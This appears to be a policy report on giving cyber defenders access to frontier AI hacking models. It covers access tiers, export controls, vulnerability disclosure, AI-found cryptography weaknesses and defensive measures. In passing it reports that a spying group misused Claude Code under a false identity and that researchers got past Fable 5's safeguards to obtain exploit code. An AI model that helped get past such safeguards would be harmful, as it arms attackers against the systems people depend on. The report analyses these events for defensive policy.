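| GPT-5.5-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Approval for Blue makes almost no difference to these requests, so the decision that matters most for safety is who gets into Red.

OpenAI checks applicants' identities, makes them sign legal statements about their work, and monitors what they do. Since September 1, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that keeps out a thief who has stolen only a password. The company warns that customers who don't let it keep records of their requests may not get the more permissive models, because it can't see how those customers use them.

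These checks would have hindered the espionage group that misused Claude Code by posing as a security firm. But an identity check doesn't reveal what someone intends. A patient intelligence service could set up a real security company, or recruit an employee at one that OpenAI has already approved.

By September, about 2,000 organizations and workspaces had approval, roughly ten times as many as in Glasswing after its June expansion. OpenAI was more careful with GPT-6 Cyber, its most dangerous model, which it rates as Critical. Bot Mutiny reports that the model went first to a select group of Daybreak Red customers in November, and that OpenAI plans to extend access to the rest.

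### CISA and ENISA had to wait

CISA's job makes it an obvious candidate for early access. But two unnamed sources told Axios that it still lacked Mythos Preview in April 2026, when the NSA and, reportedly, CAISI had it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do. Neither Anthropic nor CISA would comment.

Nobody has publicly explained why CISA lacked access to the model. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce, and the president had proposed cutting up to $707 million more from its budget. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". The weakened agency may have been slow to ask for access, but Axios could not establish whether the turmoil played any part. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials negotiating wider access for civilian agencies. Still, companies that run critical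 infrastructure often rely on CISA to tell them which threats to deal with first, and it is hard for CISA to advise them well about a model it cannot try.

OpenAI didn't offer GPT-5.4-Cyber to US government agencies for defensive work at launch, but it says it gave the model to CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute for testing.

European institutions had even less access. Mythos Preview had found flaws in software that European banks and governments use every day, but no EU body could see the findings. Finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and the European Commission met four or five times without agreeing, and that Commission officials then flew to San Francisco. EU law at the time did not let the Commission compel Anthropic to share the model. The French bank BNP Paribas and the AI company Mistral began developing a European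 alternative.

Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The following week, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its new model, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. The offer came in writing from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led OpenAI's side of the discussions.

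At the end of May, Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) attributes the news to unnamed people, but ENISA soon confirmed that the two sides were discussing terms. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* explains that one open question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. This is a fair concern, because an agency that uses a company's model to search its own networks also shows that company where those networks are weak.

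### The June order against foreign nationals

While those talks were going on, the US government stepped in.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| June 12 | The government bars foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic turns them off for everyone |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organizations |
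| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. It covered foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, because export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for Americans too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

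Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. The company later learned more about the reason: Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic obviously wanted to reach that conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, so Amazon and the government could check.

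Officials may also have acted because they feared a China-linked group would use the bypass to reach Mythos's abilities, according to anonymous sources. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats this as unconfirmed. Even if it is true, it only explains the action against Fable 5. Vetted Mythos 5 users already had fewer safeguards and didn't need a bypass, so taking the model away from a British or German defender did nothing to fix the flaw Amazon had found.

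Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. It also promised to look for security problems itself, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a June 30 letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required".

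American organizations lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so partners may still have had Mythos Preview. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links the NSA's partial loss of access to the Pentagon's separate dispute with the company.

Allies waited longer for access. When the restrictions ended, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved US organizations. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA later got Mythos 5, but not the newer version, 5.1. According to an insider, the UK's AI Security Institute didn't have 5.1 either. The European Commission and ENISA are now working on a plan for access to such models, including a secure testing platform that should be ready by the end of 2026.

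While the order was in force, the cyber agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that AI-powered attacks could be months away. They urged organizations to use AI in their own defense, Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* reports. But at the time, citizens of four of those five countries were not allowed to use two of the best models for that work.

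### Should companies or governments choose?

AI companies know their models best and can approve a user in days, but they also have customers to please. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were early Glasswing partners, and they also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. The three probably belonged on the list anyway, since so much depends on their software. But an outsider can't tell whether a less important organization got in because of its security needs or its business ties.

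Georgetown analyst Jessica Ji and her colleague Andrew Lohn think governments should lead. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), they argue that AI companies have filled a gap left by cuts to agencies such as CISA, and that their incentive is to limit their own liability and bad publicity rather than to secure the country. They also point out that the hardest work is getting patches safely into old, understaffed systems that have to run all the time, which an AI company has little control over.

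This is a good argument for giving governments a role, but the US government used that role badly in June. It sorted people by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether somebody is a trustworthy defender, and it acted without published criteria. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* considers the lack of a set approval process the main lesson of the episode. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that requires a transparent process and technical evidence.

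Governments and developers could divide the job of deciding who gets access first. Governments could publish the criteria and name a few public bodies that always get early access, including CISA and its counterparts in allied countries. Developers could check applicants, watch for misuse and explain any refusal. The June 2 executive order already lets developers and the government pick trusted partners together, but neither has published how they will do it. A short public rule would also have helped CISA in April, because its access wouldn't have depended on separate negotiations.

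### Small utilities, volunteers and poorer countries

A small water utility usually needs someone to repair its systems more than it needs access to a model. Such organizations have long lacked the money, staff and time for cyber defense, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Giving thousands of them direct access to a permissive model would create thousands of accounts to protect, many at organizations with no security staff.

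OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to American water and power operators, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The $1 billion program offers defenders subsidized access, training and technical help, which OpenAI wants them to use within six months. The company doesn't explain how it values the access. If it values the access at its usual prices, the program will cost it less than $1 billion.

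The most promising part of OpenAI's approach is probably a small pilot that combines access with training and hands-on help. It is run with MS-ISAC, an organization that shares threat information and security services with thousands of American public bodies, including utilities, hospitals and schools. OpenAI also works through security firms that already know their customers' systems and can use the models on their behalf. Both arrangements let many small organizations get repairs while only a few skilled teams hold accounts.

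Open-source maintainers write code used in a large share of the world's software, but many of them are volunteers, and a stronger model can produce more vulnerability reports than they can handle. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, experts check each finding and help write the patch, while the maintainer decides what to accept. This is the right kind of help for maintainers, but it covered only 41 projects in OpenAI's latest figures.

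Poorer countries have been promised the least. OpenAI started its program in the United States and said it would expand to "partner countries", and Anthropic intends to extend Glasswing's reach. Neither has said what a country with little money and no special relationship with Washington will get. Those countries benefit when Microsoft or Google patches a product they use, but that doesn't fix a flaw in, for example, a tax system that a local contractor wrote fifteen years ago, and the contractor is unlikely to be in Glasswing. Developers and richer governments could pay for a regional team to search such systems and stay until the repairs are in place, which would cost far more in salaries than in model usage.

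### Does restricting access only delay the danger?

Yes, but the delay can be worth a lot. In the earlier illustrative example, defenders need nine months for repairs and attackers get an equal model in month eight. Suppose the developer is ready to share its model in month two. If it releases the model to everyone without safeguards, attackers and defenders start together, and defenders are exposed for nine months. If only defenders get it in month two, their exposure falls to

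2 + 9 − 8 = 3 months.

Staged access most benefits the people who already have it. A defender who is left out and has to wait until month eight to start is still exposed for nine months, unless someone with early access has made the repairs for them.

Critics can point out that Anthropic's lead over its main rival was short. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that by May 7, a month after the Mythos announcement, tests suggested GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, but a week later it released Fable 5 for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company changed its position.

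A rival company can catch up before attackers do. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both came with safeguards, and neither company published the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better comparison because it is an open-weight model and did about as well as Mythos 5 in the British network tests. Its weights came out in November, about seven months after Glasswing began. On that evidence, staged access gave defenders a lead of roughly seven months over attackers who depend on models they can download. The lead was shorter over anyone who got past the safeguards on GPT-5.5 or Fable 5, and there was perhaps none over a state with a strong model of its own.

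Ji and Lohn are right that access controls are temporary, so a developer should plan to relax them. Once anyone can download a model that does the same things, keeping a restricted one from ordinary defenders protects nobody. For attacks on networks like the ones in the British tests, a downloadable model may already match Mythos 5.

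## Who should be told when an unreleased model finds a serious flaw?

Whoever can repair the flaw should be told first, in private, and everyone who has to install the repair should be told as soon as it is ready. The model's developer can usually report a flaw without revealing the model, because the report only has to describe the faulty software. Disclosure is much harder when no single organization can repair the flaw. In 2026, for example, unreleased models found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's encryption.

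### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure means privately telling the people who can fix a flaw, then telling the public later. Suppose a researcher notices the missing check in the clinic software from the first section. The usual steps are:

1. The researcher confirms the flaw with test accounts and writes down which versions have it and how to trigger it.
2. The researcher sends this report privately to the software's maker. If the maker doesn't answer, or if several makers use the same faulty code, a coordinator can step in. Carnegie Mellon University runs one with US government support, using a platform called VINCE.
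3. The maker reproduces the flaw, then writes and tests a patch.
4. The two sides agree on a date for going public. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, normally allows 90 days, and Carnegie Mellon's coordinators normally allow 45.
5. The maker releases the patch with a public notice, and the flaw gets an entry in CVE, the standard list of known flaws.
6. Clinics install the patch. The researcher may keep the exploit private for a few more weeks to give them time.

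The deadline is there because a maker that faces no publicity may put off the work indefinitely.

Telling a product's maker about a flaw can also mean telling a government. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products sold there to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days of learning of them. Chinese officials could therefore learn of a flaw in a multinational company's product weeks before anyone has a patch.

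### When a government has the flaw

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw may want to keep it for spying. US officials are supposed to settle such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Bradbury's *CISA launches security bug reporting program* says this process lets intelligence officials secretly store flaws as potential weapons.

Under rules the White House published in 2017, an agency that learns of a zero-day reports it to the NSA, which runs the review. Other agencies then have about a week to say whether they have a stake in the flaw. If they can't agree, a review board decides. The board includes the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, as well as departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Energy, which have more reason to want the flaw fixed. It weighs how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw,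 and what intelligence the government would lose by revealing it. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it has to reconsider every year.

The government disclosed 39 flaws this way in fiscal year 2023, including ten it had reviewed in earlier years. It did not publish how many it kept secret.

If Anthropic finds a flaw and reports it straight to Mozilla, the flaw never enters this process, but a flaw that the NSA finds using Anthropic's model should go through it. The case is harder when a developer tells the NSA first, because the rules exempt flaws that researchers intend to disclose quickly but also allow agreements with private partners to limit what the government reveals. A developer can avoid this problem by telling the software's maker before it tells the government, or at the same time.

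### More flaws and less time

AI strains both processes by finding so many flaws. Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by June 2026, and open-source projects were already struggling to keep up, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*. If a maintainer receives 300 valid reports on the same day and can fix two a day, 120 of the flaws will still have no patch when a 90-day deadline expires. Publishing those flaws would mostly help attackers.

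The equities process would also struggle with thousands of flaws. If its review board spent half an hour on each of 3,000, it would need 1,500 hours, or almost nine months of full-time meetings.

The other strain is independent rediscovery, when somebody else finds the same flaw. Suppose four other groups are searching the same code, and each has a 3% chance per month of finding a particular flaw. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one group finds it within six months is

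1 − (1 − 0.03)^(4 × 6) ≈ 52%.

After a year, it is about 77%. The government's yearly review would therefore usually come too late.

These numbers are illustrative, and they are much higher than estimates from before AI models were good at finding flaws. In 2017, RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of a private collection of zero-days within a year. The same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris put the figure at 15% to 20% for flaws in browsers, phones and other software. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for flaws that AI models find.

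The independence assumption is also doubtful. Four groups that use the same model will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, so together they may be little more likely to find a given flaw than one group alone. But one model's finding a flaw suggests that similar models can find it too, in which case 3% could be far too low.

Maintainers need more time when many reports arrive at once, but a longer deadline also gives others more time to find the same flaws. A single deadline for every flaw can't account for both problems. A finder with 300 flaws should report the most dangerous ones first and agree on separate deadlines for the rest.

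### What encryption is

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) gives the example of the small padlock in a web browser, which shows that the browser has set up an encrypted connection. Anyone who intercepts the data on its way to a bank sees gibberish.

The browser and the bank don't yet share a key, so they need a way to agree on one even when strangers can read their messages. Public-key cryptography makes this possible with mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. For example, multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quick, but finding those two numbers from 3,233 takes longer. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the same problem with numbers more than 600 digits long. Similar methods produce digital signatures, which let a computer check that a software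 update came from its maker.

Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but people rely on them because mathematicians have searched for a shortcut for decades without finding one. A large enough quantum computer, which calculates using the rules of quantum physics, would be able to use a shortcut to break RSA and related systems, but no machine that large exists yet.

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers, but it replaces the vulnerable problems with ones that should be too hard even for quantum computers. NIST published the first standards for it in 2024 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Several use lattices, which are regular grids of points. These lattices have hundreds of dimensions, which makes it extremely hard to find the grid point closest to a given location. *Structured* lattices follow a repeating pattern that makes the keys smaller but might also help an attacker.

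In June 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to finish switching to post-quantum cryptography by 2035. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies' most important systems must switch by 2030 for keys and 2031 for signatures.

### The findings of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography "in recent months, while testing unreleased models". The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Both companies reported them to the US government and consulted officials about what to reveal and when.

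The maker of a browser can fix a flaw by quietly writing a patch and sending it to everyone. But a weakness in a mathematical method affects every product that uses the method, so thousands of companies have to replace it, and they can't all be told in secret.

VandeHei gives a fuller account without naming any sources. He writes that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. By his account, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies claimed less in their own statement.

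The public heard about it in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| September 9 | A magazine article warns that AI mathematics might break public-key encryption |
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes research on weaknesses in structured lattices |
| December 2 | Three US agencies warn of discoveries by AI companies |
| December 3 | *The New York Times* reports that the NSA asked for a pause in research |
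| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI explain their part |
| December 8 | The NSA denies slowing down technology |

The September article, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026), shows that the general danger was publicly known even while the particular findings were secret.

The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued the December 2 warning in a joint statement on the NSA's website. They wrote that the discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat to it, and they urged companies and government to upgrade quickly. The NSA separately told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

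### What is safe, and what the companies withheld

Anthropic and OpenAI say that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and that there is no immediate threat to the public. RSA-2048, which uses numbers of just over 600 digits, was not broken, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

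The companies did not disclose which methods are affected, how their models found the weaknesses, or exactly when. They restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to their public and internal models to keep the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The companies' own plans are a better clue to how serious they think this is. Both had expected to take several years to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. That is at least two and a half years ahead of the government's 2030 deadline for its most important systems. AI companies can change their software more easily than most organizations, and moving quickly makes them look responsible, but the people who know the details are still treating the change as urgent.

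### Why the warnings confused readers

On November 30, Anthropic announced that an AI had found a possible future attack on structured lattices, which some of the new encryption relies on. Two days later, the government told everyone to adopt the new encryption quickly, which seemed to contradict the first announcement.

The lattice research was much less alarming than it sounded. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) explains that the attack would need a quantum computer with astronomical resources to threaten the systems in use today. It doesn't improve the known attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice methods, and it doesn't weaken unstructured lattices. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices but had no practical consequences for current systems. It showed the work to outside cryptographers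 and the US government before publishing.

Matishak and Martin could not tell on December 2 whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice papers or something else. The companies did not explain until December 5 that the weaknesses were unrelated to those papers.

The NSA's technical guidance added to the confusion. The agency told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some commonly used in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin point out that none of these methods was approved for US national security systems, and that the NSA did not say any of them had been broken. The agency also suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that can't upgrade yet. A reader who knew that AI companies had found something could easily conclude that they had broken the methods on the NSA's list.

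The statement's wording was also confusing. The agencies wrote "Super Intelligence" where almost everyone else writes "AI", and they combined an old worry about quantum computers with a new one about AI. They asked for immediate action while saying the threat was not immediate. These positions are compatible because replacing encryption takes years, but the statement didn't explain this. Rumors that Anthropic had broken RSA were already spreading online, and Faisal reports that the week's warnings unsettled cryptocurrency markets. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) found that experts repeatedly said there was no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption, but still thought businesses should adopt the new methods quickly.

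### Did the NSA ask companies to stop?

Faisal writes that *The New York Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any later work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company agreed. The two reports could rely on the same sources.

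In their joint statement, the companies defended their testing, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They neither confirmed a request for a pause nor announced one. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) describes the NSA as pushing back on the reports, but the agency denied slowing down technology without saying whether it had asked for a pause. The request probably happened, but nobody involved has confirmed it on the record, and there is less evidence about whether anyone stopped work.

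### Careful disclosure without slower research

The best-known critic of slowing this research is Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a business interest in people continuing to trust and buy them.

Goldwasser welcomes coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. She thinks researchers should disclose responsibly when a discovery threatens systems in use, particularly if people need time to prepare. But she distinguishes between being careful about publishing a discovery and slowing down research. Cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and mathematical ideas can't be kept within one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop looking,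 others may still find the same weaknesses.

The joint statement cites Goldwasser for this last point, which serves the interests of the two companies because they want to carry on. But their own case supports it, since researchers at both companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other. It isn't a clear example of rediscovery, because the public doesn't know whether the weaknesses were the same.

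The main objection is that research produces results that others could steal. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would take the companies' work and use it to make progress. A pause would make sense if rivals could get the results only by theft, but it would achieve little if they were a few months from finding them independently. Outsiders can't judge which is true here without knowing how hard the weaknesses were to find. Goldwasser's position seems the better general rule, because a defender who stops looking can't know whether an attacker has stopped too. But it depends on companies protecting their results much better than OpenAI protected its research cluster in July.

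### What did months of secrecy achieve?

Secrecy kept attackers from learning where to look. It also gave officials time to check the findings and write guidance, and gave the companies time to tighten security around their most capable models. No attack using the findings has become public, but this is only weak evidence that the secrecy worked, because a spy agency that used them to read other people's messages wouldn't announce it.

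The main harm was lost time for everyone else. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A hospital that needs four years to replace its encryption, and has to keep patients' records private for another 20, risks exposing them if anyone can break the old encryption within 24 years. New encryption won't protect data already copied before the switch. If officials had issued their advice four months earlier, a hospital that acted on it could have protected four more months of records. Organizations also kept buying equipment during those months, and the NSA warned that hardware without post-quantum protection may need costly replacement.

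Other governments may have fared worse. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI mention telling only the US government. The NSA may have told close allies privately, but there is no public record of it. A European bank supervisor who first heard on December 2 found out the same day as Russian and Chinese intelligence. Before then, the NSA, whose job includes breaking codes, knew of weaknesses in encryption that its allies were using. Nothing suggests that it exploited them, but allied governments have no way to check.

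Keeping the method secret was clearly right, and the companies are still doing so. But most of the December 2 warning to upgrade could have gone out months earlier, because it didn't reveal the method or even name the affected systems. The best argument for waiting is that rivals could learn from even a vague NSA warning that a weakness exists and that an AI can find it, which would help them look for it. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than the companies expected. Without outside pressure, the delay might have been longer.

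### Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse

Software flaws have a more regular channel. The June 2 executive order directed the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with voluntary participation from AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse opened on July 14 as Gold Eagle, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

Gold Eagle is mainly supposed to coordinate searches so that groups don't scan the same code, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which repairs matter most. It removes duplicate reports and passes confirmed flaws to software makers through VINCE. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, stresses that Gold Eagle adds to the existing system. Researchers with ordinary reports should keep using VINCE directly, and companies under attack should use the usual incident channels.

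Removing duplicate reports matters more as models improve. If five companies find the same flaw with similar models, the maintainer should get one report instead of five. The clearinghouse could also measure how often different companies find the same flaw, which would replace the guessed 3% in the rediscovery example.

But Gold Eagle can't force anyone to fix a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that at launch the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The missing detail on data protection is worrying because a foreign intelligence service that obtained a collection of confirmed, unpatched flaws could use them in attacks.

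Companies also have reasons not to report flaws. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting its flaws. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former government security chief, thinks companies will be especially reluctant to report flaws that don't have a fix yet, and he wants the law to protect companies that report them. A 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information already gives some protection against lawsuits and regulators, but it was due to expire on September 30, 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Wiley Rein advises companies unsure of their protection to look for it in their contract terms instead.

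The NSA's role in Gold Eagle raises another doubt. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the agency's director among the officials who make up the clearinghouse. Bradbury reports that CISA's earlier directive about flaws in federal systems promised not to send bugs it collected to the equities process, where an intelligence agency could ask to keep them secret. The White House (2026) made no such promise when it announced Gold Eagle. The NSA would lose little by making one, since the reports come from outsiders who want the flaws fixed, and it would give foreign software makers a reason to take part.

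It is hard to say how well Gold Eagle is working. The White House said in July that it had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but neither that statement nor the accounts from late August and early September gave any figures. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, found experts who thought the government's promises were overblown but expected Gold Eagle to help somewhat with deciding what to patch first. Even modest help would be useful to a town government with one IT worker. At a security conference in August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization".

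Gold Eagle also handles only reports of flaws. A company can use it to report a flaw in a web server, but needs another route to warn that an unreleased model has become much better at finding such flaws. In the encryption case, the companies went straight to the government's security experts.

### Sharing among companies and allies

AI companies can warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about flaws in their AI systems, threats such as attempted theft, and worrying new abilities in their models. If one company reports a jump in hacking ability in its tests, other members can check their own models for one.

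This helps somewhat, but a company may not want to tell competitors about a model it hasn't announced. The Forum's members also don't run power stations or hospitals, and a Chinese developer outside the group would not be told. Rivals that share information also have to consider competition law, although the 2015 threat-sharing law gives them some protection.

Governments share warnings through their cyber agencies. The US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning in June, and the British and American testing bodies have examined a Chinese model together. But the partnership depends heavily on US government decisions. Straight Arrow reports that June's export restrictions cut off even the UK's AI Security Institute from Mythos. Inside the United States, the NSA can hold back information because the June order lets its director decide when to share the agency's model assessments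 with AI developers and researchers, according to the U.S. Senate letter about CAISI.

A workable rule would require the government that receives a warning to pass the protective advice to its allies within days, or explain in writing why not. It can share the advice without the technical details. Most countries would still be left out, so a public version should follow as soon as it would help defenders more than attackers.

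### What a useful warning contains

People can act on a warning without knowing which model prompted it, but they do need to know what to change and how soon. The two December statements show how much a few extra facts can help:

| What readers needed to know | Agencies, December 2 | Companies, December 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What is weak? | Some cryptography in use | Some cryptography that protects the internet |
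| What is still safe? | Not clearly stated | NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Is this Anthropic's lattice research? | Not stated | No |
| How soon could it matter? | No immediate and widespread threat | No immediate threat; the companies will switch by mid-2027 |
| What should people do? | Upgrade quickly | Follow the NSA's steps |

The companies' statement was shorter and more helpful, and its extra facts were of almost no use to attackers. Neither statement specified which of its systems a hospital should replace first, perhaps because that would have revealed where the weaknesses were.

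For an unreleased model that is good at building exploits, a public warning might read like this invented example:

> An unreleased AI model can turn a new browser patch into a working attack within a day. Independent testers confirmed this on 25 of 30 recent patches. The model does not get past hardware security keys. We expect criminals to have a similar ability in four to eight months, and we recommend that you shorten the time you take to install browser updates before then. We will update this notice on March 1.

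The notice states what the model can do, the evidence for this, the limits, a date and an action to take. It leaves out the developer's name, the training methods, the exploits and the instructions the testers used. The makers of the affected browsers would get the technical details separately and earlier.

The forecast is the part most likely to be wrong, so the sender should give a range and revise it. Vague alarms can also do harm, because organizations that rush to respond to several false ones may ignore the next. Senders can earn trust by eventually publishing their evidence. On the day of the warning, a developer can publish a digital fingerprint of its secret report, which reveals nothing useful about the contents. Once the report is public, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that the report hasn't changed since that day.

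## How should defenders prepare for attacks by models they have not seen?

Defenders should assume that an attacker will eventually get in through a flaw nobody has reported, and design their systems to limit the damage from any one break-in. They can do this without knowing which model the attacker has. Even a very good hacking model has to reach a machine, get into it, move on to something valuable and avoid notice, and defenders can interfere with each step.

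### What the agencies advise

The cyber agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence as the Five Eyes, issued a joint call to action on June 22, 2026. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) lists five practical actions:

- Connect fewer systems to the internet.
- Install patches faster.
- Deal with old systems that their makers no longer support.
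- Limit who can log in to important systems, and check their identity properly.
- Rehearse for a break-in.

The agencies wrote that these actions "are not new, but are now urgent". They expect new zero-days and told leaders to assume breaches will happen.

In the statement, the agencies predicted that frontier models would transform both attack and defense. They added, "The timeline is not years, it is months," but never specified what would happen within months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* interpreted this to mean that advanced hacking abilities would be widely available within the year, and noted that the agencies cited no secret sources. If the agencies meant this, they were about right, since anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro by November.

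Singapore and New Zealand had already published their own advice in April. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) released its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The advisory is more practical than the Five Eyes statement because it separates what to do at once from what takes longer. The urgent tasks include patching serious flaws on internet-facing systems, requiring multi-factor authentication for administrators, and disconnecting test systems that nobody can secure.

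Much of *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, 2026) consists of questions for executives to ask, such as how their organization would cope if it had to patch more often and what happened in its last emergency exercise. Executives who can't read code can still ask these questions and notice when nobody has an answer.

### How each defense interrupts an attack

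| Defense | What it makes harder | If the attacker has a zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer exposed systems | Finding a way in | Still works for any system the attacker can't reach |
| Faster patching | Getting in through a known flaw | Fails until a patch exists |
| Strong login controls | Using a stolen password | Fails if the flaw bypasses the login |
| Separated networks | Moving from one system to another | Works unless the flaw is in the barrier itself |
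| Monitoring | Going unnoticed | May miss the entry but catch what follows |
| Tested offline backups | Holding data for ransom | Still works, but can't undo a theft |
| Running services by hand | Shutting down the service | Still works, if staff have practiced |

If a criminal's model finds a zero-day in the remote-work software used by the clinic from the first section, patching can't help until a fix exists. This is a common problem with ransomware, in which criminals lock up an organization's data and demand payment. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws used in known ransomware attacks became known because somebody was already exploiting them. Fast patching would have protected later victims but not the first ones.

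Turning off an exposed system protects against even the flaws that nobody has found, and few other measures are as cheap. The clinic might do without its remote-access software if only two of its staff ever work from home.

Once the attacker is inside, the separation between networks matters most. The clinic can keep patient records on a different network from its website and payroll, with a barrier that lets through only the traffic each network needs. Login controls can help again, because the attacker may need an employee's account to reach the next system. The Singapore agency wants organizations to detect a stolen login and respond within minutes.

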